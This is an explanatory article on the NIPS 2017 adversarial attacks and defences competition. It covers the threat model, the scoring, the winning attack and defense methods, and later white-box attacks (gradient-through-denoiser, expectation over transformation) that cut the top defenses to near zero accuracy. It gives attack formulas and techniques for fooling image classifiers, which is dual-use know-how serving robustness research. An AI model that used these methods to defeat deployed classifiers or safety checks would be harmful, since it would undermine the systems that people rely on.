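# The NIPS 2017 Adversarial Competition: its threat model and what it showed about robustness research

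## The contest's rules and the attacker they assumed

Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, ran the NIPS 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition from July to October 2017. Some teams submitted image classifiers built to resist tampering. Others submitted programs that tampered with images to make those classifiers fail, and the organizers ran every attack program against every classifier. NIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (now abbreviated NeurIPS), held its first competition track that year, and NeurIPS's *Competition track* (2017) lists the contest among five that reviewers picked from 23 proposals.

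The best defense classified 95% of the tampered images correctly on average. Within months, researchers who knew exactly how the two leading defense methods worked reduced the accuracy of both to about zero. Both figures can be right because they come from tests with different attackers and different ways of counting failures.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong label. In one set of photographs, a network that had recognized the originals labelled every altered copy an ostrich. Random noise does much less damage. Networks correctly labelled about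 half of the handwritten digits under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but none of the adversarial versions, which had far smaller changes. The problem persisted after the contest. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from pairs of pictures that look identical but get different labels.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained the weakness with simple arithmetic. A linear unit multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of values, even though none of them changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A 299-by-299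 color image, the input size of a network that several contestants used, has 268,203 such values. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

The gradient supplies the direction for each pixel. Training a network means computing how its loss $J$, a number that grows as the answers get worse, responds to small changes in the weights, and then adjusting the weights to lower it. An attacker holds the weights fixed, runs the same computation on the pixels, and moves them so as to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

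$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $\nabla_x J$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so each pixel value goes up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the most any pixel value may change (an L-infinity bound). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets each one rise or fall by up to 16.

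A single large step relies on the gradient at the original image staying accurate all the way to the edge of the budget, which it often doesn't. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took small steps instead and recomputed the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

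The step size is $\alpha$, and clipping moves any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. With a step size of one unit and an $\varepsilon$ of 16, their rule gave 20 steps. They kept $\varepsilon$ at or below 16 in most of their experiments because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. The same three researchers later organized the contest and set the same maximum of 16.

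In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the repeated attack from a random point within the budget. Researchers usually call this version projected gradient descent, or PGD, after the step that returns the image to the permitted range. To check whether PGD was missing much better solutions, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several small images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not do significantly better. PGD became a common test for defenses.

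All of these methods need the gradients of the network under attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has these gradients and full knowledge of the model's parameters and defense. An attacker without the gradients can try a transfer attack, computing adversarial examples on another model and hoping they also fool the target. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that this worked between networks with different numbers of layers, and even between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset.

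Transfer is unreliable, though. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues' paper on the contest's results, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), put the share of examples that transfer anywhere from a few percent to almost all, depending on the models and the data. The attacker's goal also matters. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, existing methods often produced transferable examples when any wrong label would do, but rarely when the attacker wanted a particular one. Attacking several models at once helped a good deal. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) reprinted a table from that work in which images built to fool four networks reduced the accuracy of a fifth, which wasn't used to build them, to 6% or less. The changes to those images had a root-mean-square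 size of about 17 units per pixel, slightly more than the contest ever allowed.

### Three tracks and one secret test set

The contest had three tracks. In the non-targeted attack track, a program had to alter images so that an unknown classifier would mislabel them. In the targeted attack track, the program also received a target class for each image and had to make the classifier choose that class. Entrants in the defense track submitted a classifier.

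The organizers chose a familiar task so that teams could reuse existing ImageNet classifiers and focus on the adversarial part. They also wanted images that nobody had tuned a model to, so they collected ones that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave teams 1,000 of these images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final.

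Google Brain announced the contest in May 2017 and opened it in early July on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Optional development rounds followed on August 1, September 1 and September 15, all scored on the 1,000 public images. Final submissions were due on October 1, and only the final round decided the winners. That round received 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

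For that round, the organizers split the 5,000 images into batches of 100 and randomly assigned each batch a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255. All attacks on a batch had the same budget, which they received at run time. The organizers' algorithm lists these four values, although one team's section of the results paper mentions 13. If the four were equally likely, the average budget was 10, and attackers had the full 16 on about a quarter of the images.

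Each attack then ran once on each batch. The organizers clipped any pixel that exceeded the budget, and every defense classified every attack's output. A program had 500 seconds per batch, or five seconds per image, and scored nothing for a batch it failed to finish. If a program failed on some images, the organizers left it out of its opponents' scores so that nobody gained or lost from a rival's crash.

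The contest used 100 cloud machines, each running one program on one batch at a time. Kurakin and colleagues justified this scale by the difficulty of testing a defense. Researchers can test an ordinary machine learning model by measuring its errors on new data of the same kind as its training data, but a defense faces inputs of an unknown kind, chosen by someone who wants it to fail. Testing a new defense against attacks prepared in advance reveals little about how it would handle an attack nobody has thought of yet. New attacks are also hard to test, since one may look strong only because its author implemented the opposing defense badly.

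A contest gives both attackers and defenders a reason to do their jobs well. The organizers thought it simulated real security much better than an evaluation by the defense's own author, though they conceded that it was "not as conclusive as a theoretical proof". They also worried that attackers might one day use similar weaknesses to take control of very powerful AI systems.

### What the attacker wanted, knew and could do

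Researchers can only claim that a defense works against a particular attacker, and a threat model specifies that attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

The attacker in the contest tried to make a classifier give a wrong label, either any wrong label or a specified one. The attacker could change every pixel value by up to the budget and pass the altered file straight to the classifier, with no camera or printer in between to blur the changes. Attacks were also limited to five seconds of computing per image, which ruled out very long searches but allowed attacks of 10 or 20 steps on several networks together.

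The contest differed most from the white-box case in what the attacker knew. Kurakin and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who can send inputs to the target and observe its outputs from those who cannot, and the contest assumed the second kind. Each attack program ran in an isolated container, had no access to a defense's parameters or outputs, and produced its images before any defense processed them. It also did not receive the correct labels, so Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, used a classifier to predict them. The closest thing to feedback was a team's score in the development rounds. The team that came second in the defense track randomly resized and padded each image, and acknowledged that the attackers had not known about this step.

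Still, these attackers knew they faced defenses, so they were not quite "oblivious", meaning unaware that any defense is in place. They could also guess what those defenses were built from, because the rules let everyone use public models. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the entry that won both attack tracks. Its non-targeted version computed gradients on eight networks together, four of which had been adversarially trained, that is, trained on adversarial examples in addition to or instead of clean images. Three of those four came from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), whose variant of the method also trains on adversarial examples computed on other, fixed models.

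Defenders built on the same public networks as attackers. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winning defense, which put a noise-removing network in front of each of four pretrained classifiers, two of them ensemble adversarially trained. The team trained the noise remover on images from 14 kinds of attack, all at a budget of 16. The second-place defense, which relied on randomization, also used a public network, and both the winning attack and Huang's used that network's gradients. So attackers often had white-box access to a large part of a defense without knowing what the defenders had added to it.

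### Three ways to score a defense

A defense earned a point for each image it classified correctly, and its rank depended on the average over all counted attacks. Preferred Networks, the company whose team came fourth in the non-targeted track, describes the attack side in the same terms: an attack's score was its average rate of success against the submitted defenses. For a defense $d$, the average score is

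$$\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

where $A$ is the set of counted attacks, $N$ the number of images, $I_k$ the $k$-th image and $y_k$ its true label. The square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The winning defense's 691,044 points and its score of 0.953 together imply that 145 of the 156 submitted attacks counted.

After the contest the organizers also computed a worst-attack score, which is the defense's accuracy against whichever single attack hurt it most:

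$$\frac{1}{N}\,\min_{a \in A}\,\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend a stricter measure, the per-image worst case. It is the share of images that a defense classifies correctly under every attack tried:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\,\min_{a \in A}\,\big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

This score differs from the worst-attack score only in taking the minimum for each image before summing, so the most damaging attack can vary from image to image. That matches a real attacker, who may try several methods on an image and needs only one to work.

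Suppose there are 100 images and two attacks. Attack A fools the defense on images 1 to 40, and attack B fools it on images 41 to 80. Accuracy is 60% against each attack, so the average score and the worst-attack score are both 60%. But the defense withstands both attacks only on images 81 to 100, so its per-image worst-case accuracy is 20%. If B had fooled the defense on images 1 to 40 instead, the first two scores would be the same, but the per-image figure would be 60%. Carlini and colleagues note that in practice the worst-attack score is often very close to the per-image figure, but this example shows that it doesn't have to be.

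Weak attacks also raise the average. If eight attacks that never fool the defense are added to the example, the average score rises from 60% to 92%, while the worst-attack score stays at 60% and the per-image worst case at 20%. The contest's defense scores pooled targeted and non-targeted attacks, and 65 of the 156 submitted attacks were targeted, a kind the organizers called much weaker.

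## Evidence from transferred attacks: the baseline model, the final scores and later attacks

The organizers gave entrants a baseline defense to beat, an ImageNet classifier made more robust by ensemble adversarial training. Florian Tramèr of Stanford had developed it with colleagues, including two of the organizers, Kurakin and Goodfellow. The same network was attacked throughout the contest and for years afterward, so its scores are a good record of how much a fixed defense's measured robustness depends on who is attacking.

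### Why training on one-step attacks can backfire

Adversarial training tries to solve a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(h(x'),y)\Big]$$

For each image $x$, the inner part is a search for the permitted alteration $x'$ that raises the loss $L$ most. The outer part adjusts the network $h$ to keep the loss low even on that alteration. Nobody can find the worst alteration exactly, and running a long iterative attack on every training image took a great deal of computation on ImageNet, so researchers took a single gradient step instead. A network can then do well in training either by becoming hard to fool or by developing a loss surface so irregular around each image that a single gradient step misses the damaging alterations that still exist nearby. Researchers call the second outcome gradient masking.

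*Ensemble Adversarial Training* documents it in a copy of the widely used classifier Inception v3 that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had adversarially trained. The attacks had a budget of 16/256, almost exactly the contest's maximum, and pushed each image toward the class the network scored lowest.

| Attack on the adversarially trained Inception v3 | Error rate |
| --- | --- |
| None (clean images) | 22.0% |
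| One step, using the network's own gradients | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from undefended Inception v4 | 36.3% |
| Two steps, using the network's own gradients | 58.3% |
| One random step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

The second row alone makes adversarial training look more effective than it was. The attack there added less than five points to the errors that the network made anyway, but it did more damage when Tramèr and colleagues computed it on a different network, which would normally weaken it. Adding a random step before the gradient step, large enough to leave the crinkled region, raised the error to 64.8%. Two gradient steps caused less error than this, so very close to the image the network's gradients were less useful to an attacker than random directions. Single-step examples computed on this network were also weak against other networks, causing 31.1% error on undefended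 Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from an ordinary Inception v3.

For each batch, ensemble adversarial training picks either the network in training or one of a few pretrained networks whose weights stay fixed, computes single-step adversarial examples on it, and substitutes them for half of the clean images. The network in training can't change a fixed network's gradients, so the shortcut no longer works for those batches. Variety among the fixed networks seems to matter less. Adding a third fixed network to the Inception v3 version only lowered its worst error on transferred examples from 34.0% to 33.4%.

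To test the method, Tramèr and colleagues attacked a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, with examples from three networks not used in its training. They ran five attack methods on each of the three and on all three together, for a total of 20 attacks. The highest error rate from any attack was 44.4% on the undefended network, 34.5% after ordinary adversarial training and 27.0% after ensemble adversarial training. The ensemble-trained network's error on clean images was 20.2%, so the worst transferred attack raised its error by about seven percentage points.

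This protection didn't extend to attackers with full access, for whom iterative attacks and the random-step attack still worked about as well as on the earlier Inception v3. The 20 transferred attacks weren't a very hard test either. The most damaging were single-step ones, because the iterative methods of the day transferred poorly, and attacking three networks at once didn't help.

The paper also offers a theorem. Informally, if a network trained this way withstands the fixed attackers from its training, then its error against a future black-box attacker is bounded, provided that this attacker is not "much stronger", on average, than the earlier ones. The proof borrows from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from some sources of data and are then applied to another. The guarantee depends heavily on the limit on the attacker's strength. Nobody can check whether attacks that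 don't exist yet will meet that condition, and the contest was set up to produce stronger ones.

### The baseline's fall from first place

In the first development round, the network came first among 70 entries with an average score of 95.3%, ahead of the runner-up's 89.9%. The images were deliberately easy, and the network classified 97.9% of the clean versions correctly, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by less than three points on average. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network's weights. In the final, it averaged 77.3% and placed 56th, scoring 1.9% against the most effective attack against it.

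The fall is suggestive, but the final used different images and a different set of attacks, attack methods had improved, and attackers could now compute gradients on the baseline itself. A clean experiment would also have run the final attacks against a model built the same way but not published.

Many of the leading attackers used Tramèr's published networks. The winning non-targeted attack used all three, and in the same team's targeted attack the baseline had two thirds of the weight when the perturbation budget was small. Preferred Networks trained a network to generate perturbations. Its eight training targets included the three published networks, and it received the baseline's gradients as hints.

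Defenders also built heavily on the public adversarially trained networks. The second-place team's random resizing and padding raised the baseline's average score from 77.3% to 92.4%. The fourth-place entry smoothed each image with a median filter before passing it to these networks.

### The winning attack, with and without the baseline's weights

The plain iterative attack follows one network's gradients so closely that its result fits the quirks of that network. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University that won all three tracks, dealt with this by adding momentum, a standard device for training networks. As *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* describes it, the attack keeps a running total $g$ of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

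$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The total starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts all steps on the same scale, and $\mu$ sets how quickly old gradients lose weight in the total. TSAIL took ten steps of size $\alpha = \varepsilon/10$ and used $\mu = 1$, so old gradients kept their full weight. Directions that recur across steps add up, while those specific to one step tend to cancel.

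Adversarial images made using Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 in 28.2% of cases after one gradient step, 22.8% after ten steps without momentum, and 48.8% after ten steps with momentum. To attack several networks at once, TSAIL averaged their logits, the class scores a network produces before converting them to probabilities.

TSAIL's momentum attack probably fooled the baseline so often in the contest mainly because the baseline's weights were public. When the team held the baseline out and computed examples on six other networks, two of them ensemble adversarially trained, the attack fooled it only 23.3% of the time at a budget of 16/255. In the contest, where the baseline was among the source networks, the same method fooled it 93.0% of the time, according to the official results reprinted in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues,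 2018). The images and some settings differed, but the contest's budgets were mostly smaller, which should have made the attack weaker.

Better transfer also mattered. The runner-up, Sangxia Huang, averaged gradients over randomly distorted copies of each image. In results that Kurakin and colleagues include, Huang's attack at 16/255 fooled the baseline, one of its source models, 87.4% of the time. It also fooled two of Tramèr's other networks, which Huang had held out, 62.8% and 58.1% of the time. The strongest attack in Tramèr's original tests had produced about 34% error on those two networks, and that figure included mistakes on clean images.

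### The final scores

For the final round, Kurakin and colleagues report the average score and the worst-attack score of the top five defenses, the baseline, and one lower-ranked entry.

| Rank | Team | Average score | Worst-attack score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
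| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

So at least one attack, written without access to the winning defense, fooled it on 88% of the images. That attack wasn't TSAIL's own, which fooled defenses 78.2% of the time on average but fooled TSAIL's defense only 13.6% of the time, its lowest rate against any defense. TSAIL's attack was the kind its defense was best prepared for, because the team had trained its denoiser mostly on iterative attacks against groups of networks.

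Rafael Moraes had the best worst-attack score of all 107 defenses but finished 24th. His entry randomly perturbed each image and then passed it to the baseline network. The baseline network alone had a worst-attack score of 1.9%, and adding the perturbation, which attackers didn't know about, raised it to 53.6%.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that defenses incorporating the method did better in the worst case. The table supports that claim weakly at most. The baseline is the purest example of the method but has the lowest worst-attack score of the seven, and TSAIL's entry also contained two networks trained with it.

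The contest's scoring barely penalized a defense for failing disastrously against a single attack. If 145 attacks counted, the attack TSAIL's defense handled worst lowered its winning score by about 0.6 points, from 95.9% to 95.3%.

Many of the submitted attacks were also weak. The organizers' one-step baseline, a 2014 method, placed 44th among the 91 non-targeted attacks, so about half of the entries did no better. Defenses scored nearly full marks against many of these, which inflated their averages. Similarity among the attacks inflated the averages further. Most entrants started from the same public networks and a few known methods, so a defense that could handle one such attack earned credit for it repeatedly.

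Other weightings would also have changed the attack ranking. Kurakin and colleagues mention an outside analysis, modeled on Google's PageRank method for ranking web pages, that put Preferred Networks' attack first instead of fourth. The Preferred Networks team took this as a sign that its attack worked especially well on strong defenses.

### Later attacks under the same rules

Researchers kept improving transfer attacks after the contest. Xie and colleagues, most of whom had built the second-place defense, used its main idea, random resizing and padding, in an attack. At each step, their program transforms the image this way with some probability before computing the gradient. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, so it depends less on the peculiarities of one network.

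They tested it by the contest's own procedure, with the same eight source networks as TSAIL. TSAIL's attack had official success rates of 13.6%, 43.2% and 43.9% against the top three defenses. The attack combining momentum and random resizing reached 20.0%, 69.8% and 64.4%. The 69.8% rate is weaker evidence, because the attack used the same transformation as the second-place defense. But the third-place defense used very different transformations, including JPEG compression, rotation and zooming, and resisted the attack hardly any better.

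The winning denoiser still held up fairly well at that point. It didn't for long. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, noticed that defended networks rely on different regions of an image than ordinary networks do. An attack tuned to an ordinary network's favorite regions therefore tends to miss. Their solution was to optimize each perturbation over many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, but small shifts hardly change a network's gradient, so they could compute it once and blur it with a fixed kernel $W$:

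$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)$$

The asterisk stands for convolution, here a weighted average over neighboring pixels. Dong and colleagues used a 15-by-15 kernel, the contest's 1,000 development images and a budget of 16/255 throughout. They computed every example on four undefended networks together, so no part of any defense was open to the attack. These are the success rates:

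| Attack | TSAIL (1st) | iyswim (2nd) | Anil Thomas (3rd) | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient step | 4.9% | 13.8% | 19.8% | 13.4% |
| Momentum | 38.6% | 32.8% | 43.9% | 32.8% |
| Input diversity | 57.7% | 51.7% | 63.7% | 45.9% |
| Input diversity with blurred gradients | 82.6% | 81.4% | 83.1% | 78.0% |

About eighteen months after the contest, an attacker with no access to its top three defenses could fool each of them on more than 80% of images. This test was harsher than the contest, partly because it always used the contest's maximum budget. Dong and colleagues had also studied how these particular defenses behaved before designing their method, which no contestant could do, although they generated the perturbations on undefended networks. But the budget doesn't explain the differences within a column, where the success rate against the winning defense rises from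 4.9% to 82.6% as the attack improves. The contest's 95% average was accurate for the attacks that existed by October 2017, but it was a poor forecast of how the defenses would do against later attacks under the same threat model.

*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) instead changed how the attack computes gradients on the source network. Many modern networks contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. A gradient flowing back can therefore go through the layer or around it. The method shrinks the part that goes through by a constant factor at each stage, so the paths around the layers contribute more to the gradient. The resulting perturbations transfer much better.

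In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a note about later attacks to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. According to the new version, the skip-connection attack had reduced their most robust ImageNet model to 22% accuracy at 16/255. In the original tests, the same kind of network had kept 73% accuracy under the worst of 20 transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also changed the abstract's claim of "strong robustness" to black-box attacks to "stronger robustness", and added a warning that more elaborate attacks could reduce it. The theorem's condition had failed because the future attackers were much stronger.

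The note says that ensemble adversarial training still helps against these attacks, but that adversarial training with multi-step attacks has superseded it now that researchers can run multi-step training on ImageNet. It also mentions a surprising finding from 2020 that training on the random-step attack, which needs only one gradient computation, can give white-box robustness comparable to that of multi-step training, given careful tuning and early stopping. Single-step training can therefore work if it avoids the shortcut.

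### Where transfer attacks stand now

There are now many more transfer attacks than in 2017. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews more than a hundred of them and sorts them into six families, including gradient-based attacks, input transformations and attacks on several models together. Test sets have grown too. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) assembles 98 undefended and 92 defended models. For ImageNet it uses a budget of 4/255, the standard of RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses. That was the smallest of the contest's four budgets, so current results can't be compared directly with those of 2017.

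At that budget, multi-step adversarial training holds up very well against transfer. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks, nine of them pure transfer attacks, on an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The strongest transfer attack fooled the ordinary model about 90% of the time and the adversarially trained model 2.9% of the time. Success rates against the adversarially trained model were 1.7% for momentum, 2.2% for input diversity and 2.8% for translation invariance. Even at much larger budgets, no pure transfer attack fooled it more than 30% of the time.

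These rates are low partly because most transfer attacks start from undefended networks, and perturbations made for those work poorly against robust ones. When Djilani and colleagues switched to an adversarially trained source, one attack's success rate against Swin-L, among the most robust networks available, rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. They also found that a defense ranked second on RobustBench against white-box attacks was often weaker against transfer attacks than much older defenses. It combines a robust network with an ordinary one, which resembles the networks attackers use as sources.

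Even attacks transferred from the better source models succeed much less often than white-box attacks. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks with full access to the model, fools Swin-L on about 26% of images at the same budget.

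## Evidence from white-box attacks on the leading defenses

When a transferred attack fails, the defense may be strong, or the attacker may have computed the attack on the wrong network. A white-box attack helps distinguish these cases because the attacker computes gradients on the defended system itself. Between February and April 2018, three papers reported white-box attacks on the methods behind the contest's top two defenses, and each attack reduced accuracy to about zero.

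### The winning denoiser

TSAIL's defense puts a denoising network $D$ in front of an image classifier $f$. The denoiser estimates the attacker's noise and subtracts it, and the classifier labels the cleaned image. TSAIL first trained the denoiser by comparing the cleaned image with the original pixel by pixel. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* reports that, on one set of images attacked at 16/255, this denoiser removed more than 60% of the pixel difference, yet the classifier got only 13.8% of the images right, slightly fewer than with no denoiser. The remaining noise grew from layer to layer in the classifier until it changed the predicted label.

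So TSAIL compared what the classifier computes from the two images:

$$L = \big\| f_l(D(x^*)) - f_l(x) \big\|_1$$

$x$ is the clean image, $x^*$ is the attacked image, and $f_l$ is the output of the classifier's layer $l$. The double bars denote the sum of absolute differences. Only the denoiser is trained, while the classifier's weights stay fixed, and training needs no labels. The contest entry used the last convolutional layer, which represents high-level features of the image. This raised accuracy on the same attacked images to 67.4% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points.

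Denoisers trained this way left more pixel noise in an image than the attacker had added. TSAIL concluded that they work partly by adding perturbations of their own that push the classifier back toward the right answer.

TSAIL measured the 67.4% in what it called a white-box test, but the team had computed the attacks on the classifier without the denoiser. Some attacks targeted Inception v3 alone, and others targeted it together with two more networks. The team had also trained the denoiser on the same kinds of attack against the same networks, though with different images. It concedes in a footnote that these "should be called oblivious attacks".

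Perturbations made for the bare classifier miss because the denoiser changes them before the classifier sees them. An attacker who has the denoiser can allow for that. Both parts are ordinary differentiable networks, one feeding the other, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the whole:

$$\nabla_x J\big(f(D(x)), y\big) = \Big(\frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}}\, J\big(f(\hat{x}), y\big), \qquad \hat{x} = D(x)$$

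The factor $\partial D/\partial x$ describes how the cleaned image changes with the input. TSAIL's test left it out. When the attacker includes it, plain PGD is enough to break the defense.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, first ran a test like TSAIL's at 2/255 and measured 75% accuracy. When they ran PGD through both networks, accuracy fell to 0%. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked TSAIL's released code and model at 4/255. They also reduced accuracy to 0%, and could make the system output a randomly chosen wrong class for every image. Neither attack exceeded 4/255, the smallest budget in the contest.

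Uesato and colleagues point to an earlier failure of this kind. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio put a denoising network in front of a digit classifier. The denoiser stopped attackers who didn't know about it, but once an attacker had access to both networks, the combined system was easier to fool than the classifier alone.

### Random resizing and padding

The second-place defense needs no training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each 299-by-299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then padded it with zeros to 331 by 331, at a random position. An image of side $r$ fits in $(331 - r + 1)^2$ positions, so the number of possible patterns is

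$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (331 - r + 1)^2 = 12{,}528.$$

Most perturbations depend on the exact alignment of pixels. Xie and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and accuracy fell to 2.6%. Enlarging the attacked images by a single pixel brought accuracy back to 97.8%.

They also tested attackers who knew about the randomization, which TSAIL had not done. In the hardest of these tests, the attacker had to fool the model under 21 fixed patterns at once, and the defense then drew its own pattern at random. Inception v3 kept 62.9% accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner method and 32.8% against a one-step attack at 10/255. They wrote that an attack on all 12,528 patterns would be stronger but was "computationally impossible".

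An attacker doesn't need to go through all the patterns. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used expectation over transformation, a technique that raises the average loss over the defense's random choices. If $t$ is a random transformation drawn from the set $T$, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, J\big(f(t(x)), y\big) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x J\big(f(t(x)), y\big) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x J\big(f(t_i(x)), y\big).$$

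At each step the attacker draws $k$ new patterns, averages their gradients and moves the image accordingly. Each estimate is noisy, but the noise largely cancels over many steps, as it does when a network trains on small random batches of data. Drawing new patterns at each step also prevents the perturbation from working only on the patterns used to optimize it, which can happen when the attacker uses 21 fixed patterns.

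At a budget of 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 8/255, the attack reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 with random resizing from 32.8% to 0.0%. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the defense ten times out of ten, and every targeted attack met this standard. Uesato and colleagues got a similar result at 2/255. In their replication, accuracy was 36% under the 21-pattern attack and about 1% when the attack sampled new patterns at every step.

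Sangxia Huang's contest attack had already averaged gradients over random distortions, but only to help perturbations transfer. In the results paper by Kurakin and colleagues, the second-place team claimed that informed attackers "still cannot break this defense completely in practice".

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses, including random resizing, all from papers accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by a defense's design. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

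Some of these results are also relevant to the contest's third-place entry, which used JPEG compression among other transformations. JPEG rounds its values, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the compression normally to compute the classifier's output, but computed the gradient as if the compression had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradients were slightly wrong but accurate enough to defeat JPEG compression as a defense.

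### The ensemble-trained network and logit pairing

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* claimed only black-box robustness, and its own tests showed that iterative white-box attacks succeed against the defense. Later measurements show how completely these attacks succeed.

Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who came fourth in the defense track, attacked the contest's baseline using adversarial examples with a perturbation size of 16/255. Examples computed on an undefended Inception v3 fooled the baseline 10.6% of the time, and examples computed on seven undefended networks together fooled it 23.8% of the time. The rate rose to 94.4% for examples computed on four adversarially trained networks, one of which was the baseline itself.

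In another sign of trouble, which Xie and colleagues don't discuss, this network's accuracy rose as the attacker's budget grew. They attacked it with one gradient step, using its own gradients, on images it normally classified correctly. Its accuracy was 84.4% at a budget of 2/255, 87.4% at 5/255 and 90.2% at 10/255. An attacker with a larger budget should never do worse, and Athalye and colleagues list this kind of pattern among the symptoms of masked gradients. Label leaking may also have contributed. A one-step attack that uses the correct label can leave traces of it in the image, which an adversarially trained network learns to use.

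Two of the contest's organizers then tried to build something better. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained on multi-step attacks at ImageNet scale, which took 53 machines about six days, and added a penalty to the loss:

$$J(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\big(z(x_i),\, z(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

$J$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $z(x_i)$ and $z(\tilde{x}_i)$ are the logits for a clean image and its attacked version, $d$ measures the distance between them, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. TSAIL had made a similar comparison in one version of its denoiser, but logit pairing changes the classifier itself.

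Kannan and colleagues measured accuracy under the strongest of several targeted white-box attacks, with perturbations of up to 16/255 and at most ten steps. An ordinary network scored 0.7% and one trained with ensemble adversarial training scored 1.3%, so that defense added almost no protection against these attacks. Multi-step adversarial training scored 3.9%. Logit pairing scored 27.9%, which looked like a breakthrough.

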